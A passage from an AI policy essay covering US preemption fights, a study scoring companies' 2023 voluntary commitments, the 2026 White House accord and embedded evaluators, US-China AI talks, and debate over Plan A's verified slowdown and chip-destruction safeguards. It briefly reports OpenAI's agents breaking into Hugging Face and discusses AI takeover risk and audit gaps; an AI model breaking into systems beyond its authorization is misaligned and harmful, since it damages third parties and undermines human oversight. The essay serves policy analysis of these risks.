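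Federal proposals have also come to restrict the states less. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the act's three-year override of state laws. In July, the same two sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

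Those three areas are most of what the state laws on advanced AI cover, so the narrower bill still seriously threatened them. In November one sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal law a minimum standard that would override only state laws that protected people less. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build better ones. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

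Whether the bill sets a ceiling or a floor matters more than almost any other choice in it. A federal ceiling without strong audits could stop other states from copying Illinois. As a floor, the same weak law would leave Illinois's rules in place and improve protection in states that have none. Even a badly diluted federal law would then be safe to pass, unless courts interpreted "more protective" so narrowly that the floor worked as a ceiling.

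Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which makes the floor more likely to pass the House. They won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The voluntary commitments that companies first made in 2023 stayed in place while legislators argued over binding rules. Sixteen companies agreed to the eight commitments in three rounds between July 2023 and July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks, and were meant to last until laws covered the same subjects.

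Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers answered every question for every company, 480 answers in all, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest together.

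The average company earned 53 percent of the available points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, or four points out of 30, though it had signed about a year after the others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

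| What companies promised | Share of companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 100 percent |
| Share information about risks with other companies | 56 percent |
| Share non-public information with the government | 13 percent |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 percent |

Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them sell products. Every company described its models' abilities, as it would have done in its advertising anyway. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. Only the lower one fits the other figures, because the five companies that scored above zero each got at most two-thirds of the points, which limits the average to about 21 percent.

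The researchers counted only public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and had good reasons not to describe its defences. A high score can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

The larger problem is that nobody scored the companies before they signed. A developer that tested its models in 2024 may have been doing so in 2022, in which case the promise did not change that practice. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign scored much higher than the eight that signed two months later, and suspect that the first seven's practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, many of the points reflect which companies signed rather than the effect of signing. The scores are also a poor guide to whether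 a law would have worked better, because no comparable companies faced the same duties under a statute.

### The White House accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord containing new promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is one page long and voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A few days later he created a federal task force, due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

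The accord had no timetable at first. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies agreed on one at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance.

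These dates fix part of the problem with the 2023 promises, which were so vague that two researchers using the same rubric disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers. Anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor by 31 December. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor had enough access to find anything, and a company that misses a date faces no fine.

Some companies had already gone further on their own. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that access matters. Outside testers used to see a model mainly just before its release, but the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in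 arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend more on the company than on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. A promise of outside testing that covers only finished models would therefore be much less useful, but the company could still say that outsiders had checked its work.

Anthropic has begun to carry out its commitment. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began receiving employee-like access in October and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's involvement is less convincing than METR's, because Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine, and it is doubtful that Accenture meets that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going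 rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

OpenAI has done less than it pledged. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and the questions they will study, but says the terms fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements were a way to keep its promises under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. If OpenAI treats the accord as the standard, a weak collective promise will have replaced that pledge within about two months. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will instead treat this first phase as a step towards full access.

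### Talks between the United States and China

The US-China dialogue has produced meetings and statements but no limits on AI. The two governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, which did not lead to a regular series. They resumed talks in September 2026, this time as part of their trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

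At the end of that month's summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. Weeks later, the details of the channel were still undecided. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. A hotline is more useful if both sides know when to call it, but even a poorly defined one might help if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure and the first country's government needed to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack.

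The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than a similar statement Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Neither country has offered a way to check the new agreement. The two sides also scheduled a second round of the dialogue for 27 November.

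In MIRI's six-stage path to a halt, this is part of stage one and the beginning of stage two. The United States and China have discussed military AI and agreed to open a channel, but they have not agreed to count each other's chips or give notice of large training runs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls, and China threatened to retaliate. The talks continued despite that dispute, which is a modest sign that they could continue through the next one.

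### What the lasting rules had in common

Biden's order and California's SB 53 covered many of the same subjects, but a new president could cancel the order by himself on his first day. To block SB 53, opponents have needed a court ruling, a vote of the state legislature or an act of Congress, and so far they have obtained none of these. This supports Asterisk's argument for putting AI rules in statute. But a statute protects a rule less well against a legislature that changes its mind than against one hostile official. Legislators weakened the European and Colorado statutes without any change of government.

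A named enforcer doesn't clearly help a rule survive. Companies fought Colorado's law partly because the state attorney general could enforce it. The 2023 White House promises had no enforcer, and they outlasted Biden's order because no company gained much by abandoning them. A rule that requires very little can last a long time. Enforcement matters more for what a rule achieves while it lasts. Nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep its promise to pause, but California can fine a company that ignores its own published framework.

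Some rules were helped by having a start date written into the law, because they took effect unless legislators acted to stop them. Anthropic's pause, by contrast, always depended on the company deciding that it was time to pause. The length of the wait also seems to have mattered.

| Rule | Adopted | Original start | Wait | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | Started on time |
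| EU bans on certain uses of AI | August 2024 | February 2025 | 6 months | Started on time |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months | Started on time |
| RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | Not yet due |
| Illinois audits | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 months | Not yet due |
| Colorado's AI law | May 2024 | February 2026 | About 20 months | Postponed, then replaced |
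| Main EU high-risk duties | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months | Postponed to December 2027 |

Every rule due to take effect within a year did so, and both rules with a wait of 20 months or more were postponed. Five finished cases are far too few to establish a pattern. Legislators also tend to allow more time for expensive duties, which companies would have resisted anyway. Still, a long wait gives opponents time to organize before anyone has seen the rule work, so the Illinois audits look more vulnerable than the other state laws.

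The incidents of summer 2026 make it harder to say whether AI rules work as a ratchet, each building on the last. The accord, the evaluator pledges and the US-China channel all came within eleven weeks of Hugging Face disclosing the break-in. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Frightened governments and companies might have taken the same steps without any earlier rules.

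The state laws are better evidence, because California and New York acted in 2025. Illinois lawmakers probably also passed SB 315 before the July break-in, since they normally finish their main session in May. But public concern about AI was rising throughout these years, and no state law has yet been through a period when concern fell. The federal rules went through one in early 2025, and the executive order did not survive it.

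There is also much better evidence about which rules were adopted than about their effects. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law's publishing and reporting requirements were never likely to prevent that, and nobody knows how many other incidents companies avoided because they had to write down their precautions and follow them.

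## When a partly kept agreement is worse than none

Most of the AI rules that governments have adopted since 2023 require so little that they can't do much damage if companies ignore half of them. A large agreement is riskier because one part may be safe only while another is working.

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the *theory of the second best*, a general result about this problem. If the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting more of the others can make things worse.

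For example, imagine a chemical company that has no competitors and pollutes a river. It keeps its price high, so it sells less and pollutes less. Each ton costs $20 to make and does $50 of damage. The first ton would sell for $100, and each further ton lowers the price by $1. The table shows the chemical's value to its buyers, minus the cost of making it and the damage to the river.

| | No pollution tax | Tax of $50 a ton |
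|---|---|---|
| One company | $400 | $337.50 |
| Many competing companies | −$800 | $450 |

A government that both breaks up the monopoly and taxes the pollution gets the best result. If it only breaks up the monopoly, output doubles from 40 tons to 80, and the river becomes so dirty that society would be better off without the industry. The tax alone is also slightly worse than doing nothing, because the monopolist was already making close to the right amount and the tax leads it to make too little.

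Lipsey and Lancaster showed that nobody can judge a half-measure by counting how many of the right conditions it meets. They didn't show that half-measures usually fail. Under Plan A, building more chips is like breaking up the monopoly. It helps if the rest of the deal holds, but may do serious harm if it doesn't.

### How a pause stores up speed

In July 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that if Plan A's deal collapsed, developers would resume improving software with far more chips than they had in 2030.

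Davidson takes the growth rates from one of the plan's supplements. Compute at first grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. After three years, at the start of 2033, it has grown by 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly a hundredfold. It then grows at the same rate for one more year and at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for the next six. That adds another 1.9 orders of magnitude, or roughly another hundredfold increase, by 2040.

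If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion *f* times faster, then *n* of them make it *f*^*n* times faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that *f* is 5. With that estimate, a collapse in 2033 (*n* = 2) would make the explosion 25 times faster, and one in 2040 (*n* = 4) would make it about 600 times faster.

Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure in August. He guessed that ten times as much compute would make research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much about ten times faster. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year with the chips available in 2030.

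| Effect of ten times as much compute | Length if the deal collapses in 2033 | Length if it collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times faster | 37 days | Under 4 days |
| 5 times faster | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 5 times faster, but 5 percent of the year's work can't be hurried | 32 days | 19 days |

The last row addresses a doubt raised by a reader of Forethought's post, that a year of progress could ever fit into a day. If an experiment takes a week, researchers with a thousand times as many chips still have to wait a week. The 5 percent is invented, but it shows that even a little unavoidable waiting matters a great deal by 2040. The estimate of 5 probably allows for some delays already, but applying it four times in a row assumes that delays never become more important, which seems unlikely. The 2033 figure is therefore more believable than the 2040 one, and even an explosion that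 lasted a month would be frightening.

If *f* is lower, extra compute matters less, so a collapse is less dangerous. But the plan is also more vulnerable to cheating, because having few chips slows a hidden project less. At the factor of 5, a project with one-thirtieth of a leading company's compute would need about 11 times as long. At Kokotajlo's lower figure, it would need only five or six times as long. Supporters of Plan A can't assume a low value when they discuss collapse and a high one when they discuss cheating.

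Algorithms would accumulate along with chips, and a country that left the deal could immediately start using every published one that governments had judged too dangerous. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips and knowledge to start their own intelligence explosion. Each might then be tempted to move first, because a rival who moved secretly could have superintelligence within a week.

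### Why the plan depends on being able to destroy chips

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most important part of Plan A is avoiding an intelligence explosion, followed by research transparency. That ranking makes sense if governments carry out the whole plan. If they may abandon it, reversibility matters most. Weaker transparency or slower diffusion would make the plan do less good, but a lack of reversibility would make it more dangerous to abandon each year it lasted.

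The AI Futures Project proposes to provide reversibility through *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States and China could each destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Both would keep the chips they had at the start, so if the deal collapsed, the world would return to roughly its 2029 level of compute.

Under the plan, engineers would design new American chips to stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. In case someone found a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in a place like Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a place like Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's sites, though the owners would probably wreck their chips first to keep the other side from getting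 them. Kokotajlo thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missile strikes on data centres in northern Virginia.

He told Lawfare that governments could adopt Plan A without any of this, but that it would be riskier. Some politicians may reject the remote switches because they don't trust the technology, and others may refuse to build the country's most valuable data centres in Mongolia. Either method alone, if it worked, would preserve most of the safeguard. Losing both would leave the extra chips in place with no practical way to remove them except an attack.

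### Why a government might not carry out the threat

Davidson's main worry is that a government would choose not to destroy the chips, partly because the fear of retaliation that deters countries from launching nuclear weapons would also deter them from enforcing the deal. If the United States started an intelligence explosion, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own.

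A government deciding whether to act would have to compare two losses. Let *L* be the loss from destroying both countries' new chips, *D* the loss if the rival's explosion ends in disaster, *p* the chance of that disaster, and *e* the share of the danger that destruction would remove. The government should act only if

*p* > *L* / (*eD*)

Suppose *D* is 100 and *e* is one-half, because the rival may already have copied its best models to somewhere safe. If destroying the chips causes an economic loss of 5 in 2031, the government should act when it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. If the economy has come to depend on AI and the loss is 30 in 2038, that threshold rises to 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but Kokotajlo also expects the economic loss to start out significant and then grow. The threat would therefore become less believable as the stock of chips became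 more dangerous.

Even the early losses would be large. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, roughly 2 percent of the country's GDP. Davidson points out that a country with working chip factories could soon rebuild destroyed data centres, and a country with billions of robots could soon rebuild the factories. The factories and robots would therefore have to be destroyed too, and by the late 2030s that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls that threatened only a small part of its business.

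China would also have a strategic reason to hesitate before enforcing the deal. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent, more than half the American amount. Enforcement would leave only the chips from before the deal, when the American share was 80 percent and the Chinese share 8 percent, so China would fall to a tenth of the American total.

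Even a government willing to act also needs time to notice the breach, agree on what it means and give the order. A week of argument would leave a month to stop an explosion that takes 37 days, but one that takes 14 hours might end before leaders reach a decision. Adding countries makes this harder. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones within China's reach.

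As a possible solution, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck the economy. Governments would also have to trust AI systems with an enormous decision during a slowdown meant to find out whether they can.

The blogger 1a3orn adds, in an exchange with Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal. Radar can detect missiles, but the sign that an AI project has become too dangerous might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. A government could also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might gain by destroying everyone's chips, and American officials would consider this before signing.

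Kokotajlo answers that the cost has to be high. If destroying chips were cheap, governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He also accepts that they might not follow through. He imagines a new American president who favours AI, and companies that have made real progress on alignment and say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments doubt this, but not enough to ruin their own economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be much better than the present race, because the world would have had several slower years to develop and criticise the safety arguments.

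That defence depends on the other governments judging the danger correctly, but his team's biggest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous. In the example above, a persuasive but mistaken safety argument could convince the other governments that the chance of disaster was 50 percent when it was really 70. They would then fail to act in the case the safeguard was meant for.

### When the gain is worth the risk of collapse

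A slowdown that collapses will still have given researchers time to work on alignment. If they have learned enough, a fast intelligence explosion in 2033 could be safer than a slow one in 2030. Developers also don't have to go at full speed just because they have the chips. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it could still help by producing evidence alarming enough to persuade leaders to shut AI development down.

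Whether this makes up for the danger depends on how likely the deal is to last. Let *R*₀ be the risk of catastrophe without a deal, *R*ₖ the risk if governments keep it, and *R*𝒸 the risk if it collapses. The deal reduces risk overall if its chance of lasting is greater than

(*R*𝒸 − *R*₀) / (*R*𝒸 − *R*ₖ)

The table uses invented risks, apart from the 15 percent that Kokotajlo gives for Plan A.

| Risk without a deal | Risk if governments keep it | Risk if it collapses | Chance of lasting needed to justify the deal |
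|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 50 percent | 89 percent |
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 20 percent | 67 percent |
| 70 percent | 15 percent | 85 percent | 21 percent |
| 70 percent | 15 percent | 60 percent | None |

In the last row, the gains in alignment research outweigh the harm from the extra speed, so even a deal that is certain to collapse is better than no deal. Someone who thinks the default risk is 10 percent would need to be far more confident in the deal than one of its authors, who gives it roughly even odds of lasting ten years. Someone whose view matches the third row could sign it at those odds.

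Only chips that exist because of the deal should count against it. If AI developed too slowly for an explosion before 2040, companies would probably have built many of the same data centres anyway, and the deal would mainly have added a store of unused algorithms. Davidson's objection is strongest if compute would be too scarce for an explosion without the deal and Plan A supplies enough.

### Restricting chips first

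Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If this deal collapsed, developers could resume building, but they would need time to make the chips, instead of already having thousands of times as many.

A commenter on Forethought's post would focus on chips for a different reason. He doubts that current AI methods are close to causing an explosion, but thinks someone could find a better one at an unpredictable time. The chips companies are buying for today's models would then be ready to run it. If he is right, limiting the chip supply would reduce the danger even if forecasts about current methods were all wrong.

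Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable and would be happy with it, but he prefers to add compute, mainly because an algorithm, unlike a chip, can't be destroyed once it exists. He also suspects that new kinds of AI cause more of the misalignment risk than larger versions of familiar ones. If a safer method needs ten times as much compute, developers under Plan A could run it after waiting a year or two for more chips. Under a ban on new data centres, the same method would slow them down tenfold.

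Better software is also easier for a hidden project to steal. Davidson suggests reducing this problem with stronger security and with algorithms that work well only on very large computers. Developers could also design their software and chips together, so that a thief with ordinary chips would get little benefit. It is uncertain whether enough algorithms have these properties.

Davidson would start with chip restrictions mainly because governments could change their minds more easily. If they found they couldn't make the new software safe, they could permit more data centres and use those instead, though this would take a while. If they started by building data centres and then found they couldn't reliably destroy them in a crisis, they would have to demolish hugely valuable property in peacetime.

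Davidson and Kokotajlo mean different things by reversibility. Chip restrictions are easier to lift, but the chips themselves are also easier to destroy. Davidson has the better political argument, because a government that won't demolish its data centres during an emergency is unlikely to do so beforehand. But his argument doesn't justify rapid software progress in the meantime. The most reversible start would be to restrict new chips and introduce new algorithms slowly, though some safety methods would then be too expensive for a few years.

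### Which parts governments would drop

Governments can make an agreement harmful by keeping the parts that give them power and dropping the parts that limit that power.

According to 1a3orn, Plan A describes in detail how governments would see inside data centres and destroy them, but not how the United States and China would settle disputes before reaching that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American regulators don't. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban.

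1a3orn objects that countries usually sign agreements to limit that sort of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country doesn't simply get its way. Any procedure that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and either might refuse to give other countries the deciding vote. But without a procedure, a government can't know what it is promising to obey, and the stronger side can decide that later.

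Kokotajlo replies that his team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argues that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if countries handled everything else case by case. He compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, in which hundreds of officials were in constant contact, rather than to a treaty that settled everything in advance. That alliance had a common enemy and ended soon after the war, so it is more encouraging as an example of rivals working together in an emergency than as a model for an arrangement that has to last a decade.

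Privacy is easier to remove. Kokotajlo says that customers' conversations would be as private under Plan A as they are now, but 1a3orn thinks the guarantees are weak. Up to 100,000 H100s' worth of compute worldwide could serve consumers under a firm rule that companies keep no record of conversations. A weaker, probabilistic rule would cover up to 100 million H100s' worth, and up to 100 billion would have no such rule. If all three reached their limits, the firm rule would cover about one-millionth of the total. Governments could also drop the firm rule completely and still have a working system for inspecting each other's data centres.

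Kokotajlo accepts that they might do this. He says Plan A would still work if it allowed much more private use and dropped its ban on new open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. He also thinks surveillance would be worse in a race, where fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would know less about it. His defenders add that American officials can already access conversations on company servers. A critic answers that officials must now convince or deceive the company first, and that direct access to the hardware would remove that step.

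Another participant in the exchange argues that the problem applies to every plan that avoids concentrating power, because the people carrying it out would always prefer an otherwise identical plan that gives them more power. China, for example, has no obvious reason to insist that Americans keep their privacy, nor does the United States for the Chinese. The commenter concludes that only a complete shutdown avoids this problem. Kokotajlo replies that concentration is a matter of degree, and that several governments sharing power, some of them real democracies, would be far better than one global dictator.

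The argument about neighbouring plans is too sweeping, because governments sometimes accept limits that courts, voters or rivals can enforce. But it helps to predict which parts of a deal will last. American inspectors in Chinese data centres are fairly likely to stay, because the United States would notice their removal and could expel China's inspectors in return. No one in the negotiations would defend a rule that protects citizens from both governments. Reliable lie detectors could have the same problem. Kokotajlo hopes voters will use them to question politicians, but he admits that the powerful might instead use them to find whistleblowers.

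Negotiators could protect such rules by giving someone outside the two governments the means to enforce them. Plan A already allows for auditors from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. If those auditors controlled part of the monitoring equipment, and the equipment stopped working whenever someone disabled its privacy protection, neither government could continue the inspections without that protection. Domestic law could also help. Kokotajlo suggests the Supreme Court or a congressional committee could oversee the president's decisions about AI.

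### False assurance

An agreement can also make people feel safer than they are. Kokotajlo gives the example of auditors who visit an AI company once a month, leaving it free to do as it likes between visits. Even auditors who are always there may not recognise a dangerous project if the company presents it as harmless alignment research.

Inspection in other industries has failed in similar ways. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers randomly selected some factories, assigned auditors to them, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that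 a factory was within the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment doesn't show that the original audits were worse than none. They would have been worse only if someone relied on a false report and took a risk they would otherwise have avoided. A fire at a clothing factory in Karachi in September 2012 suggests how this can happen. It killed more than 250 people, a few weeks after auditors certified the factory under an international standard for working conditions. Buyers who relied on the certificate had less reason to check the exits themselves.

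Plan A would give audits far more influence than they had in Karachi, because governments would allow more capable AI partly on the basis of safety reports. If a government would otherwise have kept the old limit, a mistaken approval would be worse than no report. Plan A calls for publishing the research so that a company's rivals can point out problems the company would rather hide. This should help with errors that outsiders can recognise, but it won't help much if the whole field misunderstands the danger. Officials could reduce that risk by requiring auditors to list what they could not check.

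### When dangerous work moves elsewhere

Rules that cover only some countries can push the restricted activity into others. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, estimate that the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7 percent in the countries that accepted them. But the emissions caused by everything those countries consumed, including imports, did not change, so the countries had in effect moved some of their pollution abroad.

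Suppose a rule stops some AI work inside an agreement, but a fraction *q* of that work moves to developers outside it, where each unit of work is *m* times as dangerous. The rule increases total risk if *qm* is greater than 1. If a quarter of the work moves to developers who are twice as dangerous, the rule still removes half of the risk it targeted. If they are five times as dangerous, the rule increases that risk by a quarter.

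In AI, *q* depends heavily on what the rule restricts. Large data centres take years to build and need chips that only a few companies make, so a rule on chips can still cover much of the work when it moves. It doesn't prevent all displacement, since the United States had to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. Researchers and published methods move much more easily than data centres or chips. If the United States alone banned certain research, some of its best researchers might move to countries with less oversight.

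Followers can also slow down when the leader does. If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese developers rely on American ideas, a rule that stops American companies from discovering new methods is less likely to backfire than one that just pushes the same work abroad.

### Telling a harmless shortfall from a harmful one

The number of provisions that governments have failed to carry out is a poor measure of the danger. Five questions are more useful.

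| Question | Probably harmless | Probably harmful |
|---|---|---|
| If the deal ended tomorrow, what would it leave behind? | Records of existing data centres | A hundred times as many chips |
| Who would object if a provision disappeared? | A rival government that can retaliate | Only people with no say in the deal |
| Does anyone take a risk because they trust the deal? | Auditors say that they could not check a site | Auditors approve a site they barely saw |
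| Where does the forbidden work go? | It stops, or moves to slower and equally careful developers | It moves to developers with fewer precautions |
| Does the remedy become harder to use with time? | A limit stays in place until both sides agree to raise it | Destroying the chips costs more of the economy each year |

Greenblatt's claim that Plan A is fairly robust to partial implementation passes these tests in some versions and fails them in others. Verification and transparency would probably do much of the good by themselves if the deal didn't lead to more data centres than companies would have built anyway. But if compute grew a hundredfold and there were no reliable way to destroy it, a government that estimated the default risk to be low would be safer without the deal. Negotiators could guard against this by agreeing that no new group of chips starts work until both governments have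 shown, in a real test, that they can switch it off.

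## How to weigh plans that will probably not be adopted in full

Kokotajlo recommends a plan that he doesn't expect governments to adopt. Rodriguez and Cox report a 5 to 20 percent chance of something like Plan A, and a 15 percent risk of catastrophe even if it happens. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

Other figures from the same team differ a little. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consulting company, cites a range of 3 to 15 percent from one of the plan's supplements. That range may be lower because it leaves out agreements that merely resemble Plan A. The team also puts the risk of an AI takeover under Plan A at 19 to 30 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe unless some takeovers would turn out tolerably. These are rough judgements, and a difference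 of a few percentage points shouldn't change anyone's policy.

Kokotajlo seems to have become slightly more hopeful over the summer. In a Lawfare interview on 3 August 2026, the host said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent after the Hugging Face break-in, and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo didn't dispute or explain the figures, but earlier in the interview he said he was encouraged by a petition in which 1,000 AI company employees asked for the government to be able to slow AI development, and by the favourable response from OpenAI and Anthropic. Plan A gained only three of the ten points that Plan D lost, so the other seven must have gone to other plans, presumably less ambitious ones.

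### What an extra point of adoption is worth

A plan that is unlikely to be adopted can still be worth working on. Someone choosing what to work on needs to know how much their work would change the result. If a bill has a 90 percent chance of passing whatever they do, they have no reason to campaign for it. A plan with a 2 percent chance may be worth years of work if they could raise that to 4 percent and the plan would prevent a disaster.

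Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent without Plan A and 15 percent with it, and that governments have a 10 percent chance of adopting it. The 15 percent is Kokotajlo's, and the other numbers are invented. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 15 = 46.5 percent. Each extra percentage point in the chance of adoption lowers that risk by 0.35 points, so a three-point rise would lower it by about one point.

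Now consider a modest law with a 60 percent chance of passing, which would cut the risk by 1 point directly. If passing it also changes Plan A's chance by *d* percentage points, the law's expected value is

0.6 × (1 + 0.35*d*)

The law is worth 1.02 points if it makes Plan A 2 points more likely, but only 0.18 if it makes Plan A 2 points less likely. It does harm if it lowers Plan A's chance by more than about 2.9 points. The record of past treaties and AI rules is too limited to show whether *d*, the change in Plan A's chance, is usually positive.

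These sums treat adoption as all or nothing. Suppose instead that governments that adopt Plan A have a 50 percent chance of keeping it and gaining the full 35 points, a 30 percent chance of diluting it and gaining 10, and a 20 percent chance of letting it collapse and adding 15 points of risk. Adoption is then worth 17.5 points on average, half as much as before. The law is worth 0.81 points if it helps Plan A and 0.39 if it hinders it, and it would have to lower Plan A's chance by more than 5.7 points to do net harm. Someone who expects governments to carry out Plan A badly therefore has less reason to oppose a modest law because it might hinder Plan A.

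The value of adopting a plan also depends on what governments would otherwise have done. Hamamoto reproduces Eli Lifland's estimates of the chance that people avoid an AI takeover under each plan. Each estimate is a median across the ways a government might carry out the plan, so it already allows for some poor implementation. Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, says he isn't at all confident in the exact figures.

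| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72 percent | 3–15 percent |
| B: sabotage of Chinese AI projects | 50 percent | 8–15 percent |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45 percent | 8–25 percent |
| C: the leading company slows down briefly | 40 percent | 10–20 percent |
| D: race | 25 percent | 25–50 percent |

Moving the United States from Plan D to Plan A would gain 47 percentage points, while moving it to Plan C+ would gain 20. Campaigners should therefore prefer Plan C+ if it is more than about 2.4 times as easy to achieve as Plan A, even if it leads to nothing further. If Kokotajlo is right that domestic regulation makes a deal with China more likely, the case for starting with C+ is stronger.

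Even the authors disagree about how much Plan A would gain. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo gives people a 10 percent chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, while Greenblatt gives 55 percent. All the authors' figures for Plan A fall between 70 and 81 percent. Raising the chance of getting Plan A instead of Plan D by one percentage point is therefore worth at least twice as much to Kokotajlo as to Greenblatt, although they recommend the same plan.

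### When every step has to succeed

In 1966 the US government promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works and business loans that were supposed to create some 3,000 jobs. Hardly anyone opposed the programme, but years later it had created few jobs. In their 1973 book *Implementation*, the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky traced the programme through 30 decision points, which required 70 separate agreements between officials, businesses and other groups. If each agreement had a 99 percent chance and they were all independent, the chance of getting all 70 would be

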